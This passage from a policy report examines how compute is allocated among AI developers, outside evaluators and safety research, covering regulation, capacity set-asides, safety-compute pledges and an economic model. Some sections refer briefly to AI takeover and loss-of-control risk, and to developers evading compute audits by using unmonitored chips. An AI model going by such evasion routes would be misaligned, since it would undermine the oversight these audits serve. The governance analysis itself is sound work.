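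$2.00 direct cost + $1.50 forgone profit = $3.50 an hour

At that price, the provider earns the same from either customer, so it has no financial reason to prefer one. The chips also go to whoever will pay most, which protects investment but does not help users with little money.

| Market | Forgone profit per hour | Price per hour | 64 accelerators for two weeks | 64 accelerators for a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
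| The chips would stand idle | $0 | $2.00 | $43,000 | $1.1 million |
| Normal demand | $1.50 | $3.50 | $75,000 | $2.0 million |
| Shortage | $5.00 | $7.00 | $151,000 | $3.9 million |

In a shortage, the direct cost stays at $2.00, but the forgone profit rises because other customers bid more. A university that could just afford its cluster at $3.50 cannot afford it at $7.00, even though the provider is treating it like everyone else. If a regulator held the university's price at $2.00, the provider would give up about $2.8 million over the year. Equal treatment doesn't require that subsidy, though a legislature might reasonably want to provide it.

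Another weakness of the formula is that a provider competing with its customer can count lost sales of its own product as an opportunity cost. In the earlier example of a compute monopolist, the AI service sold for $100, the compute cost $30, and the provider made $50 on each sale of its own. The formula sets the price of compute at $30 + $50 = $80, which is what the monopolist would have charged without regulation. This keeps the provider from excluding an efficient rival but does not make the service cheaper.

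The formula would produce absurd prices if applied literally to evaluators. In the earlier example of two evaluators, a test of the provider's own model cost the provider an average of $6 million in lost profit. Spread over 64 accelerators for two weeks, that comes to $279 per accelerator-hour. A rule for evaluators should count only what another customer would have paid for the chips and exclude any losses the provider might suffer from what the evaluator publishes.

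FERC capped opportunity-cost charges for transmission at the cost of expanding the line. Without the cap, a utility could have earned more by leaving a line congested. The equivalent cap for compute would be the cost of adding accelerators. It would work well when chips are available but badly when Nvidia has sold its output months ahead, because nobody could then add accelerators at the capped price.

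### The EU's gatekeeper cases

The Digital Markets Act (DMA) is the EU's main law for regulating large digital platforms in advance. It imposes a list of duties on companies that the European Commission designates as gatekeepers. The Commission does not have to prove that a gatekeeper is dominant, which is the requirement that most complaints about cloud providers fail to meet under ordinary competition law.

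The European Commission's *Commission launches market investigations on cloud computing services* (2025) announced inquiries into Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Microsoft Azure. On 25 June 2026, the Commission reached the preliminary view that it should designate both as gatekeepers under the Digital Markets Act (DMA). Neither meets the DMA's numerical thresholds, but the law allows designation on other grounds. *Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services* (2026) cites the companies' investments, their large, established customer bases, and the cost of switching. It adds that customers now choose a cloud partly for its AI tools and partnerships, and that AWS and Azure seem to keep much of the new demand from AI within their own ecosystems.

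By 6 December, the Commission had not announced a final decision on designating AWS and Azure as gatekeepers under the Digital Markets Act (DMA). *EU set to name AWS and Azure DMA gatekeepers in November* (Stan, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to decide in November, though Bloomberg's sources warned that the date could slip. *EU Set to Name AWS and Azure Gatekeepers Under the DMA* (Pritchard, 2026) cites two unnamed Reuters sources who still expect both designations. If designated, Amazon and Microsoft would have six months to comply, and could be fined up to 10% of worldwide sales for a breach, or 20% for repeated breaches.

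None of the DMA's duties governs how a cloud provider divides accelerators between its own laboratory and its customers. The ban on self-preferencing is about ranking, such as the order in which an online marketplace lists its goods. The requirement to offer fair and non-discriminatory terms of access applies only to app stores, search engines and social networks. Press reports make these duties sound closer to Order 888 than they are. Foo, writing for Reuters, mentions limits on self-preferencing, and Stan writes that the rules stop gatekeepers from favouring their own products.

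Some other duties would help rival developers in smaller ways. A gatekeeper may not use its business customers' private data to compete with them, which addresses part of Anthropic's concern. It must also help customers move their data and may not make cancellation unreasonably difficult. Customers have more bargaining power when they can leave, if another cloud has chips available.

Amazon objects that the EU already regulates the cloud through the Data Act, and that more rules could deter investment in Europe. The Data Act overlaps with the DMA on switching, and from 12 January 2027 it bans providers from charging customers to move to another cloud. But it has no rules on how providers allocate chips either.

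The Commission opened a third investigation in November 2025 to assess whether the DMA's existing duties suit cloud computing. This inquiry matters more for access to compute than the two designations because it could lead the Commission to update those duties. A rule on how gatekeepers allocate scarce capacity would fit the inquiry's subject, but the Commission has not proposed one.

The Commission's preliminary finding does not cover Google Cloud. The Commission chose the two largest cloud services in the EU, which makes sense for complaints about switching. But this choice leaves out the most obvious company for complaints about favouring a provider's own frontier model, since Google owns Gemini outright and the in-house models of Amazon and Microsoft are further behind. Even a strict new duty on gatekeeper clouds would not apply to Google's TPUs unless the Commission opened another case.

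### British and American proposals

Britain's CMA completed an investigation of the cloud market in July 2025, finding that Amazon and Microsoft each received 30–40% of British spending on cloud infrastructure. It objected to fees for moving data out, technical obstacles to switching, and the terms on which Microsoft licenses its software for use on competitors' clouds. It did not find that discounts for committed spending were harming competition, although such discounts favour customers who can sign long contracts.

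The inquiry recommended that the CMA consider giving Amazon and Microsoft "strategic market status", and again left out Google. A company with this status must follow rules that the CMA writes specifically for it. British law lets those rules forbid the company from imposing discriminatory terms or using its position to favour its own products. The CMA could therefore write a rule about accelerators without new legislation, which the European Commission probably could not do under the DMA's present list. The CMA would first need evidence that Amazon or Microsoft was treating customers unfairly when allocating chips, but the 2025 findings were about other problems.

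The United States has no equivalent of FERC for the cloud. *How to Regulate the Cloud* (Ramzanali, 2025), from the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, a university policy group, proposes a federal law and supplies sample text for it. The law would combine structural separation with a neutrality rule and requirements that customers be able to move data and connect services from different clouds. It would also include security measures, such as requiring providers to verify who their customers are.

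Ramzanali argues that the largest cloud companies are at once suppliers, customers, competitors and investors. Ramzanali puts the combined market share of the three largest at two-thirds, close to that of the top three American airlines (63%) and broadband providers (68%). The comparison supports monitoring the industry more than breaking it up, since the airline market is about as concentrated without structural separation. Conflicts of interest are the better argument for separation, and they are strongest at Google.

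If Google had to sell its cloud business, the new owner would have no reason to protect Gemini by refusing an auditor who wanted to test it. But the new owner would face the same shortage of computing power and could still prefer customers with three-year contracts. Google would also lose the advantage of designing chips and models together, which might leave customers with worse models. To address Amazon, whose main interest in frontier models is its share of Anthropic, separation would have to cover minority stakes too.

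A neutrality rule would be less disruptive, but depending on its details, it could hurt the people that advocates of open access want to help. Ramzanali criticises cloud providers for using private discounts and free credits to set a different price for each customer. These practices make prices hard to compare and can reward large customers for staying, but some researchers couldn't get compute without them. A law requiring one price for everyone would forbid a provider from charging a university less than a bank, unless Congress added an exception.

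## Reserving capacity for outside researchers

A set-aside is a fixed share of capacity that a law, contract or promise reserves for a named class of users. Unlike an equal-treatment rule, it favours those users, so a university could keep its chips even when a bank offered to pay more.

The usual justification for reserving capacity is that outside researchers create benefits they cannot charge for. A two-week test might use $65,000 of computing power and lead a developer to fix a fault that would have cost the public millions, but the people it protected don't pay the evaluator. Academics are also short of money. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026) cites a 2024 survey in which a typical academic AI researcher could use about four GPUs at a time, and 85% had no budget for cloud computing.

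A case for reserving chips for rival developers has to be based on competition, because those developers can charge their customers. Congress reserved channels on cable television partly to promote competition.

### Leased channels on cable television

American cable operators chose which channels their subscribers could watch, and some also owned channels. An independent channel might therefore depend on a competitor to reach viewers, much as Anthropic depends on Google for chips. In 1984 Congress required the larger operators to set aside channel capacity for programmers they did not own.

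The U.S. Code's *Cable channels for commercial use* requires cable operators to reserve channels for outsiders: 10% on a system with 36 to 54 channels, and 15% on larger systems. Most smaller systems are exempt. On systems with up to 100 channels, the operator first subtracts the channels that federal law requires it to carry, such as local broadcast stations. A 100-channel system that has to carry 20 of these must reserve 15% of the other 80, or 12 channels.

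The operator may not consider the content of a leased programme, except to refuse indecent material or to the extent needed to set a reasonable price. A similar rule for compute would stop Google from asking whose model an evaluator planned to test.

The main problem was price, because the law lets the operator charge enough to protect its own business. A programmer can sue, but the court must presume the price is reasonable unless there is "clear and convincing evidence" that it isn't. The court also may not consider what the operator charges its own channels, though an equal-treatment rule would depend on that comparison.

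In 1992 Congress told the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to set maximum prices. The FCC based them on the "average implicit fee" that other programmers paid for carriage. Under the version adopted in 2020, according to LexBlog, the operator takes the monthly revenue from a package of channels, subtracts what it pays for the programmes and divides the rest by the number of channels. If a package of 50 channels brings in $600,000 and the programmes cost $400,000, the maximum is $4,000 a month per channel. The formula resembles a charge for opportunity cost, since it roughly preserves what the operator earns from an average channel, but it does little to help a programmer who cannot afford that price.

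The FCC had tried to lower prices in 2008. The cable industry's trade association said the new formula would bring rates "approaching zero", and a federal appeals court suspended the order. The suspension lasted more than a decade, until the FCC withdrew the order (Federal Register, 2019), and the FCC was still working on the price 35 years after Congress created the reservation.

In 2019 the FCC also stopped requiring cable companies to lease channels part-time. Since then, a programmer has had to lease a whole channel for at least a year. Cable companies had shown that part-time leases usually brought in less than they cost to administer, and the FCC thought small programmers could put their work online instead. The low revenue suggests that demand was low, although it could also reflect low prices. Evaluators who want chips for two weeks most resemble those part-time programmers, so a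 compute reservation would need to protect short bookings explicitly.

Operators could use the reserved channels themselves until an outsider signed an agreement. They could also fill up to a third of them with certain minority or educational programming, even from companies they owned. They therefore had little reason to seek outside programmers and some reason to make leasing slow and expensive.

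### Satellite channels, telescopes and airport slots

Satellite television's channel reservation is closer to what academics need because it is for non-commercial users. The U.S. Code requires operators to reserve 4% to 7% of their channels for educational or informational programmes, with a slightly lower minimum for some operators. The FCC chose 4% in 1998, according to its report on satellite television. At that rate, a system with 200 channels must reserve eight.

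The law caps the price at half the direct cost of providing the channel, excluding any revenue the operator could have earned from a commercial channel. This settles the pricing question that troubled cable for decades. Operators choose among the qualified applicants, and FCC rules limit each program supplier to one channel while demand for channels exceeds supply. Link TV, a non-profit world news and documentary channel, reached American homes through a reserved channel. As with cable, operators may use the reserved channels for other purposes until someone fills them.

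Chilean astronomers have for decades had a share of observing time on telescopes that the European Southern Observatory (ESO), an intergovernmental organisation, built in Chile's northern desert. An agreement announced by ESO (1995) gives them privileged access to up to 10% of the time on all its present and future telescopes there. ESO says the time goes to "meritorious proposals".

A decade later, ESO cited a Chilean Academy of Science study that found the number of astronomers in Chile had doubled over 20 years and their publications had risen eightfold. Telescope time was not the only cause, because ESO was also contributing €950,000 a year for fellowships, regional programmes and other support. Barandiaran, who studied the growth of Chilean astronomy, credits both privileged access and policies that encouraged universities to cooperate, but argues that the way the field grew kept it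 dependent on foreign science. Leighton reports that some researchers want Chile to demand a larger share of observing time, or to spend tax revenue from the telescopes on education and science.

Reserving a large percentage of a pool yields little capacity if the pool is small, as can happen with airport slots. At congested European airports, an independent coordinator allocates take-off and landing slots free of charge. An airline that uses a series of slots at least 80% of the time can keep it for the next equivalent season, so the pool contains only new, returned or forfeited slots. Under EU rules adopted in 1993, half the slots in the pool go first to new entrants if enough of them apply. If an airport has 1,000 slots a day and only ten enter the pool, five are reserved for new entrants, or 0.5% of the total.

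| Reservation | Share | Price | Who chooses the users | Unused capacity | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cable channels | 10–15% of channels, with exclusions | Up to an FCC maximum | The operator, without regard to content | The operator may use it | Decades of price disputes; part-time leasing ended |
| Satellite channels | 4% of channels | At most half the direct cost | The operator, among qualified non-profits | The operator may use it | National carriage for some non-profit channels |
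| ESO telescopes in Chile | Up to 10% of observing time | Part of the agreement with the host country | Selection on scientific merit | Other astronomers can use it | Rapid growth, with continued dependence |
| European airport slots | Half of the pool | Free | An independent coordinator | Goes to other airlines | Little effect where the pool is small |

The Chilean case is the most encouraging for researchers because the reserved share applied to all of a valuable resource, applicants had to show merit, and funding covered people as well as telescopes.

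### Existing offers and laws

A Brazilian law reserves part of some commercial data centres' output, though not specifically for researchers. Its Redata scheme suspends federal taxes on equipment for data centres that meet certain conditions. BMA's *Redata* (2026), a law firm's summary of the final bill, describes a duty to offer the domestic market at least 10% of the computing and storage services installed under the scheme, or 8% in less developed regions. The bill became law on 15 September 2026, according to Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 278, de 2026* (2026).

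If there is too little demand in Brazil, the company is still not allowed to export the reserved services or use them itself. This gives it a strong reason to find domestic customers, whereas a cable operator could use empty channels itself. But chips could stand idle during a worldwide shortage.

A company can avoid the duty by investing an extra 10% of the value of the equipment it bought under the scheme in approved research and development. For $1 billion of equipment, that would be $100 million. Any Brazilian business can be a customer, and the main condition does not require a discount for universities.

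The temporary measure that preceded the law had an option better suited to researchers. Mayer Brown's *PM 1,318* (2025) explains that a company could provide capacity free to scientific institutions, or to public bodies for developing policy, and count it more than once toward the 10% requirement. The government had yet to set the multiplier, but if it had been five, giving away 2% would have met the requirement. The measure also left the definition of "capacity" to later regulations, which might have measured it in racks, electrical power or something else.

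Companies' voluntary programmes for researchers offer less security. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examined the programmes behind 12 projects that evaluated AI for African languages or settings, and found that none offered long-term access with automatic renewal. Amazon's research credits ran in 12-month cycles, while OpenAI allowed reapplications at its own discretion. None of the commercial programmes made public its rules on what researchers could publish. One project, IrokoBench, relied on five short-term sources of support.

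Adan and colleagues want developers and cloud providers to offer multi-year access, including to a model's internals when an evaluation needs it. They also want evaluators to receive compute and model access directly instead of through a lead institution. In an international test of AI agents in 2025, for example, Kenya's AI safety institute wrote ten new tasks on fraud and phishing, but Singapore's institute ran them. Adan and colleagues do not suggest a percentage of capacity to reserve.

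The non-profit Center for AI Safety (CAIS) already reserves a small cluster for safety research. Its *Compute Cluster* describes 256 Nvidia A100 chips that researchers can use for free, with help from staff. Neither this cluster nor the companies' programmes guarantees outsiders a fixed share of a commercial cloud.

### One per cent of a large cluster

Suppose a law reserves 1% of a cluster of 100,000 accelerators for outside researchers.

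1,000 accelerators × 8,760 hours = 8.76 million accelerator-hours a year

8.76 million × $3 an hour = about $26 million a year

A reservation of 1,000 accelerators would give evaluators a lot of compute. Fifteen evaluators could use 64 accelerators each at the same time, and if each project took two weeks, the cluster could serve 390 projects a year. Alternatively, 250 academics could have four accelerators each all year, twice what the typical respondent in the 2024 survey could use. But 1,000 accelerators are far too few to train a frontier model, so the reservation would do almost nothing for a large rival developer.

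The cost to the provider depends on what researchers pay and what other customers would have paid. The figures below assume that the direct cost is $2 an hour and that the provider could have rented out every hour.

| Price to researchers | Provider gives up if the market price is $3 | Provider gives up if the market price is $7 |
|---|---|---|
| Free | $26 million | $61 million |
| $2, the direct cost | $9 million | $44 million |
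| The market price | Nothing | Nothing |

Free access suits academics without a cloud budget, but users tend to waste computing time when it is free. Charging researchers only the provider's direct cost would discourage some waste and protect them from a surge in prices. Reserving chips at the market price would still help an evaluator that has money but cannot sign a three-year contract. A provider could offer all three, with free hours for small projects and a charge for large ones. Free access should also include storage and ordinary servers, because the chips are little use to a researcher who cannot pay for these.

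Other customers might bear some of the cost. If the provider recovered all $26 million from users of the other 99,000 accelerators, the hourly price of each accelerator would rise by about three cents, or 1%. If only one provider had to reserve capacity, its competitors could undercut it, and it would probably have to absorb most of the cost. In a shortage, reserving 1,000 chips would also raise market prices slightly, though less if the researchers had previously been renting chips themselves. These costs are a weak objection to a 1% reservation but a serious one to a 15% reservation like cable's.

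### Defining the base

A provider could shrink the reservation without breaking the rule by classing most of its chips as unavailable. If it had 100,000 accelerators, it might say that 60,000 belong to its own model developers, 20,000 are under long contracts and 5,000 are spares. One per cent of the remaining 15,000 is 150 chips, enough for two evaluators with 64 each. One per cent of all 100,000 would be enough for 15 evaluators. Long contracts already cover much of the new capacity, so a share of uncommitted chips could be close to nothing.

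It is safest to calculate the reserved share from all the chips the provider operates, including those for its own models. A percentage is better than a fixed number because training compute for notable models doubles roughly every five months, so 1,000 chips would soon look small. But the provider would have to honor existing customers' contracts, so the share might apply only to new chips at first. Congress gave cable operators a similar transition by not making them drop the channels they were already showing.

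The provider could also offer its oldest chips, or 1,000 chips spread across so many sites that no two evaluators could get 64 on one network. The rule would need to require a representative mix of chips and a minimum size for each connected group. An exemption for small clusters would create another loophole if a company could split a site between two subsidiaries. A levy of 1% of cloud revenue would avoid many of these arguments, since accountants already check revenue, but it would raise money instead of providing chips.

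The definition of a user matters as much. If the provider's own safety staff counted as researchers, the provider could fill the reserved capacity with work it would have done anyway, much as cable operators could fill part of their reserved channels with affiliated programming.

### Chips or queries

Reserved chips would help academics who study open-weight models, but most evaluators of closed models need to be able to query them. The developer, or a cloud provider that hosts the model with the developer's consent, would have to provide that access.

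At $10 per million tokens, $26 million buys about 2.6 trillion tokens. That would pay for about 1,300 evaluations at the $20,000 each estimated earlier. Supplying the tokens would cost the developer less than $26 million if its list price includes a profit.

The reservation should set a minimum speed as well as an annual total, because a developer could otherwise release the tokens too slowly. It should also specify whether it covers unreleased versions of the model and versions without safety filters.

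### Choosing the users

If a cloud provider chose who used the reserved capacity, it could favour researchers who were unlikely to embarrass it, such as those testing competitors' models. Stanford HAI found that companies' rules on independent evaluation were "inconsistent, opaque, and burdensome", and that some of their researcher access programmes were unresponsive.

An independent panel would be better, but providers could still influence it. Its technical experts might have worked for Google or hope to work there, and the panel would rely on the provider to say what capacity was available. To limit this influence, the panel could decide only whether each applicant was competent and had a workable plan, then hold a lottery if too many qualified. It could also publish how long applicants waited and why it rejected some. A lottery would sometimes pass over the best project, so the panel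 might reserve some capacity for urgent tests.

Reserved capacity is most valuable in a shortage, when a provider has the strongest reason to take it back, so letting the provider suspend the reservation whenever demand is high would defeat its purpose. Evaluators with a launch deadline could have guaranteed hours, while academics whose experiments can stop and restart could use interruptible ones. Another possible safeguard, similar to the satellite rule of one channel per supplier, is to limit how much capacity any one group can hold while others are waiting.

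Some reserved hours will go unused. If the provider may resell them and keep the money, it has the same reason as a cable operator to make applying difficult. If nobody may use them, as could happen in Brazil, valuable chips will sit idle. A better rule would let the provider sell them at short notice and pay the proceeds into a fund for researchers. If 40% of the hours in the example went unused and sold for $3 each, the fund would receive about $10.5 million a year. The provider would then have no financial reason to keep researchers away, though it might still want to if it feared what they might find.

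Confidentiality is a reason to let evaluators choose their provider. An evaluator testing Gemini might reveal its methods or early results to Google by running the analysis on Google's chips, so it could use reserved chips at Oracle instead. If an evaluator can't switch providers, encryption and limits on which employees can see its work would reduce the risk. Providers would also need to know who their users were, because someone could use free accelerators to train a dangerous model rather than study one. The panel could check identities and plans once for all providers, without sharing the details of each test.

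### Vouchers and pooled purchases

Many of these arrangements would be unnecessary if a fund gave researchers money for compute. About $26 million would buy the same 8.76 million accelerator-hours at $3 each, and researchers could choose the cheapest suitable chips. If the fund gave cash instead of vouchers, they could also use it to pay staff.

The African projects offer some support for this approach. Adan and colleagues rated only two of them highly for independence. One, by Sunbird AI in Uganda, used a foundation grant, and the other used university computers and paid cloud services. Projects that relied on providers' credits scored lower, but partly by definition, because Adan and colleagues count a grant as under the evaluator's control and credits as only partly under it or not at all. Sunbird's study needed about 20 GPU-hours, which would cost about $60 at $3 an hour.

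Some projects lack people more than chips. In another of the 12 studies, hospitals in five African countries supplied ultrasound scans, while a team in Barcelona designed and ran the evaluation on a single consumer graphics card. Adan and colleagues conclude that a lack of expertise, institutional capacity and authority over the evaluation, rather than hardware, kept the African hospitals from doing the analysis.

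A voucher does not increase the supply of chips. If the market price rises from $3 to $7, the same $26 million buys only 3.8 million hours, and a provider that insists on three-year contracts may refuse a two-week booking at any price. A reservation protects researchers from both problems.

A fund could get much of that protection by signing a long contract itself. It could rent 1,000 accelerators for three years and let researchers book them two weeks at a time. If the long contract halved the price to $1.50 per chip per hour, the cluster would cost about $13 million a year. The fund would bear the risk that researchers left the chips idle or that newer ones made them obsolete. Something similar already works on a smaller scale at CAIS, whose 256 chips can supply about 2.2 million hours a year, a quarter of what the fund's cluster could supply. For chips, a fund seems a better first step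 than a law because it could start with one willing provider and would not have to define the capacity of an entire industry.

Money is a poorer substitute for reserved capacity when a model is closed and not yet on sale, because only the developer can provide access. Before each launch, a developer could cheaply set aside enough tokens for ten of the $80,000 evaluations costed earlier. This would cost $800,000, which a fund could pay.

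## Developers' commitments of their own compute to safety research

Developers that promise compute for safety research usually give it to their own staff. They can study unreleased models in full, so they may find and fix faults that no outsider could. But the developer chooses what they work on and publish, and can move their compute to another project, so it could give them half its compute without providing any independent evaluation.

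METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows that an outside evaluator can publish information that an employee would normally need the company's permission to publish, even when the evaluator depends on the developer for access. METR found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Chan and Huamani (2026) point out in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that Anthropic's chief executive called for the industry to slow down during METR's assessment. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, but METR could still publish its main conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and list the important evidence it could not discuss.

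### OpenAI's 20% pledge

In July 2023 OpenAI pledged 20% of the compute it had secured to date, over the next four years, to research on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike led the "Superalignment" team it created for this work. Both resigned in May 2024, and Goldman (2024) relayed a Bloomberg report that OpenAI was merging the team into its wider research.

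Fortune (2024) then reported, citing half a dozen people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had never kept the promise. The company's leaders had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for GPUs, even though its total use never came close to 20%. According to Tech Brew, the New Yorker reported in 2026 that the team's share of compute was about 1–2%, on the oldest hardware. These accounts rely heavily on unnamed insiders, but they are consistent, and OpenAI never published figures that would refute them.

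The pledge was also vague. One of Fortune's sources, whom Quartz quotes, said OpenAI had not made clear whether it meant "20% each year for four years" or "5% a year for four years". For example, if OpenAI had secured 100,000 accelerators by July 2023, the team would get 20,000 of them for four years under the first reading and 5,000 under the second.

Both readings tie the promise to the compute OpenAI had in 2023, so the promised amount would become a smaller share of the total as the company grew. If OpenAI's compute doubled every year, it would have 1.6 million accelerators by July 2027, and 20,000 would be 1.25% of them. Even if the total had doubled to 200,000 by the time the team broke up, the reported 1–2% would be 2,000 to 4,000 accelerators, fewer than the 5,000 under the less generous reading.

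OpenAI could reply that it had three more years to deliver, or that safety work by other teams should count. Nobody outside the company could have tested either argument, because OpenAI had not said how it would count the compute or who would check.

### Anthropic's estimate of 6%

Anthropic has reported how much of its compute went to safety rather than committing to an amount. On 17 September 2026, it estimated that safety work used about 6% of its research and development compute between 13 and 20 July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Research driven by AI used about 12%, though some of that may also have been safety work.

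The original post, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, presents three measures of that pace: how compute is allocated, how much of the research AI performs, and how well people oversee AI agents. Gan notes that the 6% relies on best-effort labels for a single week. A large training run that started or finished that week could have changed the percentage considerably, even if safety work stayed the same.

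If the week was typical, safety research accounted for about $580 million, or six per cent, of Anthropic's $9.7 billion research computing bill for the first half of 2026. Reserving 1,000 accelerators for outside researchers for the same period would cost about $13 million, at the $3 an hour assumed earlier. The comparison is rough, but it suggests that a developer could give outsiders generous access to computing power without noticeably reducing its own safety research.

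Anthropic says its embedded evaluators will monitor these measures. That would be a real improvement on a figure that only Anthropic can check.

### The White House accord and proposed minimum shares

On 29 September 2026, six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to monitor the capabilities and alignment of their models. Internal teams are to make sure the controls work, independent auditors to assess them, and a committee of each company's board to oversee the results. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary, and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up part of its message to the companies as "police yourselves". According to Gan, the accord sets no amount of compute for safety research and does not specify which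 other work that compute should come from.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wants binding rules. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) offers tentative proposals for slowing the development of the most capable models. According to Gan's summary, they include minimum shares of compute for customers and for "transparent" safety research, limits on which models a developer may use for its research, and a monthly ceiling on risk. If "transparent" means that the work is published, outsiders could check it, but the developer's staff would still choose the research questions.

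Two members of the group later worked out how to limit capability research, the work that makes models more powerful. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) gives an example of a developer that uses 64% of its compute for capability research and 4% for research with little or no effect on capabilities. In the blog version of the proposal, Larsen and Dean (2026) show these shares changing to 19% and 11%, with most of the freed compute going to customers. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year. They think this would probably not be enough to prevent an AI takeover.

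As a compromise, the forum post *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* (ptd, 2026) proposes that companies commit 25% of their compute to safety once models score 205 on the ECI, an index of capability. GPT-6 Astra scored 169. The 25% figure is based on nuclear power stations, where safety often accounts for 20–30% of capital costs. That is a weak basis, because the cost of reactor safety is a poor guide to how much compute safety research can put to good use. But linking the share to a capability score avoids one fault of OpenAI's pledge, since the commitment would not shrink as the company grew.

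These percentages are hard to compare because each has a different base:

| Who proposed or reported it | Share for safety | Share of what |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 pledge | 20% | Compute secured by July 2023 |
| Yoshua Bengio and others, 2024 | At least a third | AI research budgets, including work on ethical use |
| Anthropic, 2026 estimate | About 6% | Research compute in one week |
| ptd, 2026 proposal | 25% | Compute, once models reach a set capability score |
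| Larsen and Dean, 2026 example | 4%, rising to 11% | All compute, including idle chips |

If a developer uses 70% of its compute for research, for instance, Anthropic's 6% of research compute would be about 4% of total compute, the same share as in Larsen and Dean's example before any change.

### Gan's model of who gives up the compute

To give safety research a larger share of its compute, a developer can take compute from customers or from capability research. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, compares these options in a model that follows one developer for 18 months, from when AI can automate coding to when it outperforms top experts. The developer initially uses 50% of its compute for capability research, 5% for safety research and 45% for serving customers.

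Taking compute from customers reduces their service now but delays nothing. Gan assumes that the value of the service rises with the square root of the compute behind it, so each further cut hurts more. If a regulator allows customers to lose 11.5% of the value of their service over the period, their share can fall to

45% × (1 − 0.115)² = 35.2%

The other 9.8 points go to safety, which rises to 14.8%.

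Taking compute from capability research slows the arrival of better models. Because the speed of progress varies with the square root of research compute, halving the research share would cut that speed to about 71% and delay the end of the period by 4.1 months. The delay gives safety researchers more time before each dangerous capability arrives, but it also prolongs the use of models that are already risky. In Gan's baseline the extra time matters more, so moving a percentage point of compute to safety from research reduces the danger by 25% more than moving one from serving customers.

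Customers also lose from the delay, and how much they lose depends on whether the research chips can serve them afterwards. In the model, capability research ends with the 18 months and frees its half of the compute. If all the freed chips can serve customers, customers' share of compute rises from 45% to 95%, and they lose a lot when that rise is delayed. If none can, the share stays at 45% and customers lose much less from a delay.

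| Customers' share afterwards | Danger removed per unit of lost service, if customers pay | If capability research pays | Cheaper source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.084 | 0.062 | Customers |
| 45% | 0.084 | 0.111 | Capability research |

Extra compute for safety costs the same whether it comes from capability research or from customers when customers would end up with 63.5% of the compute. Taking it from capability research is cheaper below that share and more expensive above it.

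The threshold moves a long way when Gan changes some of his assumptions:

| Assumption changed | Threshold |
|---|---|
| None | 63.5% |
| Capability research starts with 65% of compute | 97.4% |
| Capability research starts with 35% | 46.6% |
| Customers may lose 34.5% of the value of their service | 106.5% |
| Nine tenths of safety learning needs no dedicated compute | 116.0% |
| Extra compute loses its value to customers much faster | 239.9% |
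| The period lasts 36 months | 60.9% |

A threshold above 100% means that a developer loses less by taking compute from capability research than from customers, whatever happens to the chips. The threshold rises when research starts with a large share of compute, because losing one percentage point then barely slows it. It also rises when customers have already given up a lot of compute, because they value what they have left more highly.

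Gan applies this to Anthropic, whose accounts for the first half of 2026 show that at least 73% of its compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers. Once capability research takes more than 64% of compute, it is the cheaper source of compute for safety work in every case, so he concludes that Anthropic should fund extra safety work by slowing capability research. He concedes that the 73% includes free users and other internal uses, so the research share could be lower. OpenAI's research share was about half in 2025, below the 64% threshold, so its cheaper source would depend on whether customers could use the freed chips.

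Gan's catastrophe figures follow from the risks he assumes and are not estimates of real risk. He takes a 75% chance of losing control of AI from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and sets the effectiveness of safety research so that a 12-month pause at the start would cut that chance to 40%. On those assumptions, raising the safety share to 14.8% lowers the chance of catastrophe to 58%. Spending more of the safety compute early, at the same cost to customers, lowers it to 51%. If he assumes a 25% starting chance instead, the early spending lowers it to 14%. The threshold is 63.5% in both cases, so his answer about who should pay does not depend on the starting risk.

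Gan's model is much less useful for deciding who should control the safety compute. He assumes that the developer does what the regulator wants and has no aims of its own, which removes the main reason for having outside evaluators. He also assumes that a given amount of safety compute is equally productive whoever directs it. If outsiders find faults that employees overlook or cannot publicise, giving them a small amount of compute could be worth more than his model implies.

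### How to check a developer's figures

Any minimum share of compute for safety research requires developers to track how much they use for that purpose, which they don't yet do. In the stock registration filing that Gan cites, Anthropic says it plans and assesses its compute "on a total basis rather than by individual workload".

Dean and Larsen propose a system with four steps. First, the developer logs every job on its chips, including the accelerator-hours, the type of chip, the time and the person or account responsible. For each research job, it also records the code, the data and any other jobs that job started. For customers' queries, it records whether the answers later fed into training.

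The developer then converts all the hours into a common unit, such as H100-equivalents, uses AI and human reviewers to sort the jobs into categories, and estimates how much compute was idle. Third, it publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with its methods, its likely error rate and descriptions of around 30 randomly chosen projects from those it classed as having little effect on capabilities. Finally, an outside auditor verifies the disclosure. Dean and Larsen would start by making the disclosure part of the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires, and later move it to financial reports or another channel with real penalties for false statements.

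A sample of 30 projects could catch large-scale mislabelling. Dean and Larsen would choose projects in proportion to their compute, so larger projects are more likely to be sampled. If 10% of the compute in the category really went to capability research, the sample would include at least one mislabelled project about 96% of the time. If only 2% did, the chance would be 45%. The auditor would still have to recognise from the project's description that it was mislabelled.

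Developers could also hide work altogether. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that the way around almost any limit on AI research is to do the forbidden work on unmonitored chips. A developer's dependence on the cloud helps reveal hidden work, because an auditor could compare Anthropic's logs, for example, with bills from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX. Google runs Gemini in its own data centres, so an auditor would have to rely more on Google's own records.

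Dean and Larsen do not think their basic method is robust enough to verify a slowdown. They argue that additional measures could limit the error to about 6%, even if the developer tried hard to cheat. No developer has yet built such a system, so this claim needs testing.

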